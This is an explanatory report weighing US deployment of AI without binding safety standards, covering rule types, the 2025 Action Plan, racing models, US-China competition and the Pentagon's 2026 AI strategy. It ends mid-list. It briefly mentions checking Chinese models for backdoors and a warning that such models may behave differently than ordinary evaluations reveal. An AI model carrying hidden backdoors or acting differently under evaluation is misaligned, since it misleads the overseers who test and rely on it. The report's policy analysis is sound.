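# Deploying AI Without Binding Safety Standards: The Case For and Against

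## What counts as a binding safety standard, and what governs AI without one

Governments, armed forces, schools and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) for work in which a mistake can injure people or deprive them of a job or a benefit. In the United States, most of this use falls under no AI-specific rule that an outside authority can enforce. Supporters argue that competition, above all with China, makes delay the greater danger. Critics argue that untested systems without enforceable limits put the public and national security at risk.

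An AI safety standard sets requirements for how people test, build or use an AI system. It is binding if an outside authority can enforce it with a penalty or a ban. Whether a rule meets that definition depends on who must obey it, who checks that they do, and what happens to someone who breaks it. A rule may do some good but is not binding if it applies only to volunteers, if the only inspector works for the company being inspected, or if breaking it has no consequences.

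### How four kinds of rule fare

A statute meets the definition most easily. New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties will apply whether or not a developer agrees to them, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

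A binding standard isn't necessarily strict, though. A developer in New York writes its own safety framework, so a company could comply fully with a fairly modest one. Congress has not passed a comparable national law. According to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development*, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have circulated a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish and carry out catastrophic-risk plans before deploying new models. Deployment means putting a system to real use, as distinct from developing or testing it.

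An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agency heads must obey it, the White House monitors their compliance, and the president can overrule or dismiss an official who ignores it. It mostly doesn't bind private companies unless a statute gives the president power over them. President Joe Biden's order of October 30, 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used one such statute, the Defense Production Act, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

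In his order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Donald Trump told the federal cybersecurity agency to issue "Binding Operational Directives" to protect civilian agencies' computer systems, but he asked officials to design a "voluntary framework" for AI developers. As such orders usually do, it ends by stating that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A person harmed by an agency that ignored the order would need some other law to sue under.

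Orders are also easy to undo. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, one of 78 actions cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told his advisers to identify agency actions under the old order that might obstruct the new policy. He also gave the budget office 60 days to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, which shows that agency memos, too, depend largely on the president's support. When Trump returned to frontier models in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the move but complained that the administration was redoing something "it hastily dismantled in its first year" (O'Brien, 2026).

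Whether a requirement comes from a statute or a memo matters in practice at the Pentagon. A Barrier Removal Board there can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

A company's usage policy lists what its customers may not do with its AI. Customers accept the policy as a condition of service, and the company watches for breaches and can cut off anyone it catches. Losing access may hurt a user more than a small fine would. But no outside authority enforces the policy. The company can rewrite it or make an exception for a customer it wants to keep, and a powerful customer can refuse the terms. Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) orders national security agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no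 company can prevent the use of an AI system on which their missions depend.

Voluntary pledges are the weakest of the four. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI), committing to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it to reporters as morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory that dismissed its auditor would break its word and might damage its reputation, but the accord itself gives no authority the power to fine it.

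Outsiders cannot always see what a voluntary arrangement contains. Three months after the June order, advocates asked Trump to publish the framework that officials had drawn up under the order for reviewing frontier models. They also asked that the process be public and its development transparent (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, nobody outside the government and the companies can judge whether a developer has followed the framework.

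Some arrangements fall between a voluntary commitment and a legal duty. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the June order as voluntary in form, but noted that it comes with classified benchmarks administered by the National Security Agency and a window for government review before release. A company that hopes to sell to the government may not feel free to decline. That pressure is real, but it is hard to measure and could disappear if political priorities in Washington change.

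### Rules before the fact and after it

A developer or user must satisfy a before-the-fact rule before using a system. For example, a drug manufacturer must run trials, and nobody may sell the drug until a regulator has reviewed the results and approved it. After-the-fact rules let people act without prior approval but impose liability or punishment once harm has occurred. Most fields use both. A driver needs a license before driving on the road and can still be sued after a crash.

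In the June 2026 order, Trump chose to prosecute criminal uses of AI rather than require developers to get permission for new models. He ruled out reading the order's section on frontier models as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. In the next section, he told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud.

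That combination is typical of the permissive approach, which lets AI be deployed without prior approval and relies on voluntary commitments, existing law and correction after harm. Critics use the word "permissive," but so does Greenberg Traurig's neutral summary for clients, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), which refers to the administration's "permissive regulatory environment." Trump's own phrase, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is "minimally burdensome."

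The case for addressing harm after it occurs rests partly on the limits of what regulators know. A regulator who must approve a system in advance has to know what to test for, and BBB National Programs, in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), observed that new capabilities emerge faster than agencies can write rules. Approval also takes time and money from every developer, including the many whose products would never have hurt anyone, and the burden is heavier for small companies. Liability spares the developers of harmless products that burden. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to be careful even without inspections, and it probably knows its own system better than an inspector would.

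But that reasoning depends on conditions that AI does not always meet. The victim has to know what happened, and a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that software made the decision. The company has to be able to pay, and it may not be if the harm is very large. Some defendants, including governments, are legally protected from many lawsuits. And a court can do little for a bereaved family beyond awarding money. Where these conditions fail, the threat of paying later deters much less, and the argument for checking systems beforehand is stronger.

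### The law that applies anyway

Existing law still applies to AI that has no binding safety standard. Under product liability law, which in the United States is mostly state law, a person injured by a defective product can sue the maker, often without having to prove carelessness. The law is less settled for AI than for a faulty ladder. Courts first have to decide whether the software counts as a product, and the plaintiff then has to show that a defect in it, rather than the user's own choices, caused the injury.

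The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in commerce, so a company that lies about the safety of its chatbot breaks federal consumer protection law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the commission's chairman to issue a statement on how that prohibition applies to AI models. The statement was to explain when the act overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. Applied this way, the act would also protect AI companies from those state laws.

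Federal civil rights law forbids discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, and it still applies when an employer lets a model make the decision. The main difficulty is proving discrimination, since the evidence may be inside a vendor's system that neither the applicant nor the employer can examine.

When the government buys AI, it can write safety terms into the contract. NSPM-11, for example, requires national security agencies to put the AI they adopt through testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agency grants a temporary waiver. Contract terms bind the vendor, but the purchasing agency decides whether to insist on them and may not do so if it is in a hurry.

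The law of war binds armed forces whatever tools they use. Commanders must distinguish combatants from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. These rules don't set an acceptable error rate for a targeting system. The detailed requirements for test and evaluation (checks, before and during use, of how a system performs and fails) come largely from the military's own policies, which its leaders can revise. NSPM-11 gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the main directive on autonomous weapons.

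The government can also use older law before any harm has occurred. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump had disclaimed any licensing of new models, his administration took export-control action over Anthropic's latest models because of cybersecurity concerns, according to BBB National Programs. By June 15, Politico was reporting that the government might soon modify the action. The episode suggests that a state with a permissive policy can still intervene. It also shows a drawback of improvising, because Anthropic had no published standard to read in advance and plan for.

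### US federal policy since January 2025

Federal policy has favored speed throughout this period, though in 2026 the White House took up voluntary review of frontier models.

- January 20, 2025: Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- July 23, 2025: The White House released America's AI Action Plan, a set of nonbinding policy goals, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) put it, which rests on the view that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy," a line that Cleary Gottlieb quoted in *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America's Path to Global AI Leadership*.
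- December 11, 2025: Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a bill for their preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.
- January 9, 2026: The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, adopted a strategy for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance," in the words of the Department of War (2026) memo.
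- June 2, 2026: Trump signed the executive order under which developers may choose to give the government early access to their most capable models.
- June 5, 2026: Trump issued NSPM-11 to speed up the adoption of AI across the national security agencies, a step that the privacy group EPIC described as removing guardrails in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).
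- September 29, 2026: Six companies signed the White House accord.

None of these steps gave private developers a general, enforceable duty to test a model for safety before releasing it. The White House did propose ideas for a federal law in 2026. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists them as a proposal that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator.

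### The choice of cases

Evidence from one setting does not easily transfer to another. An army answers to its chain of command and the law of war, a benefits office to statutes and appeals, a school to parents and its district, and a company to customers, investors and the courts, so light oversight that works for one may fail badly for another. The ten cases that follow therefore come from the military, civilian government, schools and private companies. Some favor the permissive side and others favor its critics, because disasters alone would show only that deployments can go wrong.

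## America's AI Action Plan and the argument from competition

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in 2025, is the fullest official statement of the case for speed. Three of Trump's advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios for science and technology, David Sacks for AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio for national security. They wrote that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win, as it won the space race. The plan's recommendations to federal agencies are not binding.

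### What the plan removes, speeds up and tests

America's AI Action Plan asked the White House budget office to work with every agency to find and revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment," including memos, guidance and agreements between agencies as well as formal regulations. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the stance as clearly deregulatory. The plan also told agencies that award AI funding to consider each state's AI laws, and to limit a state's funding if those laws might make the money less effective. It said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" in the states, but its only test of prudence was that a law not be "unduly restrictive to innovation."

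The plan also called for a review of every Federal Trade Commission investigation that began under Biden, to make sure that none advanced theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation." It called for reopening the commission's past orders and settlements where they had that effect. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called the plan's deregulatory measures extraordinary and some of them unprecedented. These reviews weaken the case for the permissive approach, which depends on enforcement after harm.

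Much of the rest of the plan concerns speed. To help companies build data centers faster, the White House proposed exempting the projects from some environmental reviews and opening federal land to them. It called for a "try-first" culture in American industry, with regulatory sandboxes where firms could quickly deploy and test AI tools if they agreed to share their data and results. Federal agencies were to provide frontier language models and training, as far as practicable, to every employee whose work could benefit from them. The armed forces were to adopt AI "aggressively." The government was also to help American companies sell allies a complete package of chips, models and applications, so that those countries would not turn to China.

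America's AI Action Plan still called for a good deal of testing. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI was also to examine Chinese models for backdoors and publish guidelines for agencies to evaluate their own systems. The military's research agency, DARPA, was to start a program on interpreting and controlling AI. The plan's reason for the program was that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use "where lives are at stake."

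Almost none of this testing is mandatory for developers. CAISI was to work "in partnership with" the companies, and no recommendation gives it the power to demand a model or stop a release. Goodwin counted one use of the word "safety" in the document, in the phrase "safety-critical." That count is a little unfair, because the advisers wrote at length about evaluation, robustness and security, but it does reflect their priorities.

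Elsewhere, America's AI Action Plan proposes binding rules. AI might help someone design a dangerous pathogen and order its DNA from a commercial supplier. The plan would therefore require every institution with federal research funding to use only DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation." It also calls for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and for the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias." This last requirement governs how a company builds its product, though only if the company wants federal contracts. The administration therefore objects to rules that slow American developers and users of AI, rather than to binding rules in general.

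### The premises and the people who hold them

The argument behind the plan has four premises:

- Leadership in AI decides which country will have the most economic and military power.
- America's rivals, above all China, will not wait while it writes safety rules.
- Safety rules slow down the companies and agencies that have to follow them.
- A country that loses time cannot make it up later.

Together, these premises imply that the United States should avoid binding safety rules even if some deployments go wrong. The conclusion follows only if all of them are true. If a country can make up lost time, for example, a safety rule causes only a delay, which may be worth accepting to avoid an accident.

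The White House argued in the plan that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. When the plan came out, Sacks likewise said that the country "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, as quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

Vice President J. D. Vance had made the case five months earlier at a summit in Paris. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the delegates, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He said it would be "won by building," and The Washington Times (2025) reported that he meant power plants and chip factories in particular. He also said he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window," a qualification that critics tend to leave out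 but that Hodges (2025) noted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the Paris speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* calls a "try-first" culture essential and argues that a light-touch policy would bring competition and investment.

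Supporters usually also argue that developers learn how a system fails by putting it to use, a claim that is easiest to check with driverless cars. They say existing law on fraud, discrimination and defective products already covers most of the harm AI might do. They also say early rules help companies that are already large enough to comply with them, a point Vance made in Paris when he said that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents."

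None of these premises concerns how much harm haste might cause. A supporter can reply that losing to China would cause more harm. Whether that reply works depends on how competitors behave when moving faster is also more dangerous, a problem researchers had modeled years before the Action Plan.

### A model of racing developers

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

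A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are so close in ability that cutting safety is the easiest way to get ahead.

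Armstrong and his coauthors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They first considered the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering its safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), where the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

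If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it can be more careful when its lead over the runner-up, Δ, is bigger. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the lead is larger than *e*. With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster, and one ahead by 0.6 runs a 40% risk.

With μ set at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

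| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know least about where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing the danger by building trust between nations and groups, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

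The percentages are not forecasts, since the link between skimping and disaster is an assumption of the model. The model also has only one race and one prize, and no team gets a second try. It does explain how teams that all want a safe outcome can end up with a dangerous one. In the model, a binding standard would set a minimum for *s*. This would remove the temptation to go lower if it applied to every team, but applying it to only one would let the others win the race. A US law could set that minimum for every developer in the United States, where companies compete with one another as well as with China, but not for a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou.

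### An invented game between two countries

A smaller example, with invented numbers, helps show which assumptions matter. Two countries race for an AI prize worth 100, which the winner collects unless there is a disaster. The risk of disaster is 5% if the winner kept its safety standards and 20% if it dropped them, and each country loses *D* in a disaster. Each country has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If only one drops its standards, its chance rises to 70% and the other's falls to 30%.

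This example sets *D* at 50. If both countries keep their standards, each has a 50% chance of winning and the prize survives 95% of the time, so each country's expected prize is 47.5. Subtracting 2.5 for the 5% chance of losing 50 leaves 45. If only one country drops its standards, it wins 70% of the time and keeps the prize in 80% of those cases, so its expected prize is 56. The risk of disaster rises to 15.5%, so subtracting 7.75 leaves 48.25.

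| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if *D* = 50 | Payoff if *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 45 | 37.5 |
| Drop | Keep | 48.25 | 25 |
| Keep | Drop | 20.75 | −2.5 |
| Drop | Drop | 30 | 0 |

At *D* = 50 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by dropping its standards whatever the other does, so both drop them and get 30, although both would get 45 if they kept them. The White House's reasoning fits this case well, because a country that keeps its standards alone gets the worst result in the column.

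At *D* = 200, a country whose rival keeps its safety standards does better by keeping its own (37.5) than by dropping them (25), so mutual standards are stable if each side trusts the other. But a country that is sure its rival will drop its standards still does better by dropping its own (0 against −2.5), so distrust can lead both to drop them even when neither wants that outcome. Keeping standards becomes the better response to a careful rival when *D* rises above about 81. Just above that level, a country needs to be very confident in its rival. At *D* = 100, it should keep its standards only if it thinks there is at least a 78% chance that its rival will do the same. At *D* = 200, a one-in-six chance is enough.

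The result is just as sensitive to how much speed a country gains by dropping its standards. If it gains none, each country's chance of winning stays at 50%, and at *D* = 50 a country does better by keeping its standards whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 45 rather than 33.75 if the rival keeps its own standards, and 41.25 rather than 30 if the rival drops them. A country whose rival keeps its standards gains from dropping its own only if doing so raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 66%.

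People who accept all of this logic can still disagree about policy because they weigh the harm and the speed differently. The game also has only one round, whereas real governments can watch each other and respond, which makes mutual restraint easier. But this works only if each government can see what the other is doing, which is hard to do when most safety testing happens on private computers.

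### How far ahead the United States is

According to an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the lead at six to nine months in November 2026. The lead looks smaller when measured by performance. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These figures are compatible with a lead of several months, because when the best models all score close together, a difference of a few percent can still represent months of work.

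Americans disagree about how Chinese developers stay so close to their American competitors. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit gains in efficiency. To the extent that the committee is right, moving faster does not secure a lasting lead, because rivals can train on the output of each new American model.

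The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. The estimated total is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Inner Mongolia site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has today.

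One Chinese site does not represent the whole country, and two others may be slightly larger, but broader estimates also put the United States ahead. Wang estimated that it had about seven times China's total computing capacity, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimated about nine times. For new chips alone, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projected that Huawei would produce roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total. The national gap is probably smaller than the gap in chip production because Chinese companies also rent or smuggle American chips.

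Much of this lead comes from US export controls, which are binding rules, but the government has not applied them consistently. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved buyers in China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review such sales case by case. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. In November 2026 the US government tightened the rules on renting, and companies now need licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Beijing also restricts Nvidia chips, because it wants Chinese laboratories to buy Chinese ones. A government worried about its lead could probably protect it better through chip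 policy than by leaving chatbots and hiring software unregulated at home.

Critics conclude that the United States can be careful without losing its lead. Parrack argued that its real advantage is in computing power, which it would keep if it slowed down for a few months. He estimated that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. If so, the United States could make up lost time. He also argued that a lead is of little use if China can steal the models, and that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government. However, he proposed slowing research while deployment continues. His argument therefore supports the view that the United States could keep its lead despite some delay, but it has much less bearing on rules for schools or hospitals.

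Supporters can answer that seven months is not long. If a regulator took a year to approve each model, Chinese developers could release an equivalent product first. A three-month check would delay every release by three months, but the delay would not grow with each new model as long as research continued in the meantime. Whether the competition argument applies to a rule therefore depends heavily on how long its review takes and how it is designed.

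The record since 2023 also suggests that lost time can be made up. Epoch AI found that the Chinese lag varied between four and 14 months. That may change if AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, because a small lead could then compound until nobody else can catch up. Supporters of speed rely on that possibility, but it would also make a disaster worse, which in the invented game means a larger *D*.

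### Whether China is waiting

China has had binding rules on AI for years. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. To offer the public a service capable of shaping public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. Earlier rules cover recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content.

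China's rules can delay a product's release. Baidu, one of the country's largest technology companies, introduced its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after receiving official approval. This approval requirement is a binding standard that applies before release, and the United States has nothing comparable at the national level.

Critics of the Action Plan can therefore argue that China also regulates its AI developers, and that those developers have stayed within months of the frontier while obeying stricter rules on public release than their American competitors. The comparison has limits. A central aim of the 2023 measures is political control, and they require services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that threatens the state. The measures don't restrain the Chinese military, and they exempt systems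 that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, which leaves out most research and a lot of industrial use.

China's experience also gives supporters of a permissive approach some evidence that heavy state control harms business. Wang pointed out in Freedom Frequency that China has no company worth a trillion dollars while the United States has a dozen. He attributed this partly to the Communist Party, which has cowed entrepreneurs since a regulatory campaign in 2020 against the businessman Jack Ma and others. That harm comes more from unpredictable state power than from rules such as published safety tests, but a company deciding whether to invest may not draw the distinction.

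The claim that rivals will not wait is too strong for consumer products, where Beijing already makes companies wait, but more plausible for frontier research and military systems. China's chatbot rules do not show that Beijing would slow either in return for American restraint.

### Invention and use

The first premise is that leadership in AI decides national power, but a country could lead in AI in different ways. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued that for general-purpose technologies, the kind that can change almost every industry, national power depends on how widely and how well a country uses them. The common view is that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits.

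Ding's main examples come from past industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States pulled ahead economically, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. In the late 20th century, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that computers spread more widely through the American economy. In his account, countries that spread a technology well have schools and professional bodies that train large numbers of ordinary engineers, not just the elite who make the discoveries.

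If Ding is right, a few months' lead in the best model matters less than both governments tend to assume. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Wang, too, credited China with better coordinated efforts to build AI into its economy, especially in manufacturing. China also has far more new electricity to run AI, having added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States.

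Supporters of the permissive approach can also use Ding's argument. If the use of AI decides the outcome of the competition, then every rule that discourages a hospital or a factory from trying AI weakens the country's position, even if the rule doesn't apply to frontier laboratories. They can therefore answer the objection that a safety standard for software in a benefits office has no bearing on competition with China. The White House made a similar argument in the Action Plan, where it named "limited and slow adoption" as the bottleneck, particularly in large organizations.

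But the advisers' explanation for slow adoption supports the critics. They blamed distrust of the technology, complicated regulation, and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards." A hospital that cannot tell a reliable diagnostic tool from a bad one has good reason to buy neither, and a trustworthy standard would help it choose. The advisers partly accepted this, since they asked the government to bring industries together to develop national standards for AI, but they did not propose making those standards enforceable.

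Public attitudes are consistent with either view. Wang cited a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than twice the American share. He blamed the American laboratories for frightening people with talk of mass unemployment and death. A critic might reply that Americans would worry less if someone were checking the products. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic history as well as their AI rules.

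Wide use can also create dependence on the wrong supplier. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. It compared them to the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked, and removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. For the carriers, a binding rule before they bought the equipment would have been much cheaper than an order to remove it. The committee's first recommendation was to build an American alternative, which the White House also wants. The committee also recommended finding out which models American organizations are running, and it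 warned that ordinary evaluations may miss how Chinese models behave differently.

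## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its testing rules

The Action Plan called on the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned that into orders with deadlines in a Department of War strategy memo he sent to the Pentagon's leaders on January 9, 2026. He told them to build an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins." He was also blunter than the White House about the trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

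The argument from competition is probably strongest for armed forces, because an enemy can exploit any delay. Mistakes in military AI can also kill people, including the soldiers using the system.

### Waivers, deadlines and incentives

Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes contracting rules, test and evaluation, and authorizations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any of these requirements that Congress has not written into law. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." Slow approvals can be a risk in wartime. But the memo does not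 require the board to replace a waived test with a lighter one or to publish its waivers, so outsiders cannot easily tell which systems have skipped which checks.

Hegseth also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing vendors. Testers therefore have at most a month with each model unless its developer gives the government early access. The voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 could give them more time, but only with models from developers who take part.

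The memo's incentives also favor speed. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, ranks projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A program manager who delays a release for more testing will look worse on the speed measure. The memo sets no matching measure for errors, though a serious enough failure would presumably count against a project's mission impact.

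Hegseth then redefined "responsible AI," calling for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism." In 2020 the Pentagon had adopted ethical principles saying its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hegseth instead asked for models without ideological tuning and without vendor restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Neither demand concerns how often a system fails or who monitors it. He gave officials 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" and 180 days to add a clause to AI service contracts that lets the government use a vendor's AI for any lawful purpose. This any-lawful-use clause is at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo.

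### Seven projects and a chatbot portal

The memo names seven "Pace-Setting Projects," each with a single leader who reports progress every month.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Have combat units and technology companies find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Build AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
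| Ender's Foundry | Improve AI-based combat simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more dynamic and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to all military and civilian personnel |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work |

Each project had to give its intended users a first demonstration within six months, by about July 9, 2026. Progress reports go to two senior officials rather than to the public, and it is unclear whether all seven teams met the deadline.

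GenAI.mil, at least, was in wide use by then. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Its users rose from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to figures from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. This is the 1,775% increase in the headline of *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026), which notes that adoption was still under half. The 1.5 million users were roughly 43% of a workforce of about 3.5 million.

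Michael's example of a good use was an annual report to Congress, which he said the tool could help draft in five hours instead of 200. Someone still has to spend time checking the report, because a wrong figure could mislead the legislators who oversee the department. The number of users does not show how often people check the tool's output.

### The president's memorandum

On June 5, 2026, Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies with NSPM-11, which replaced a Biden memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

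NSPM-11 sets out four "pillars" of policy:

- Adoption: agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff frontier models "without delay."
- Adaptation: they should use commercial or open-source AI from varied suppliers where they can, and build their own where they cannot.
- Assurance: the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
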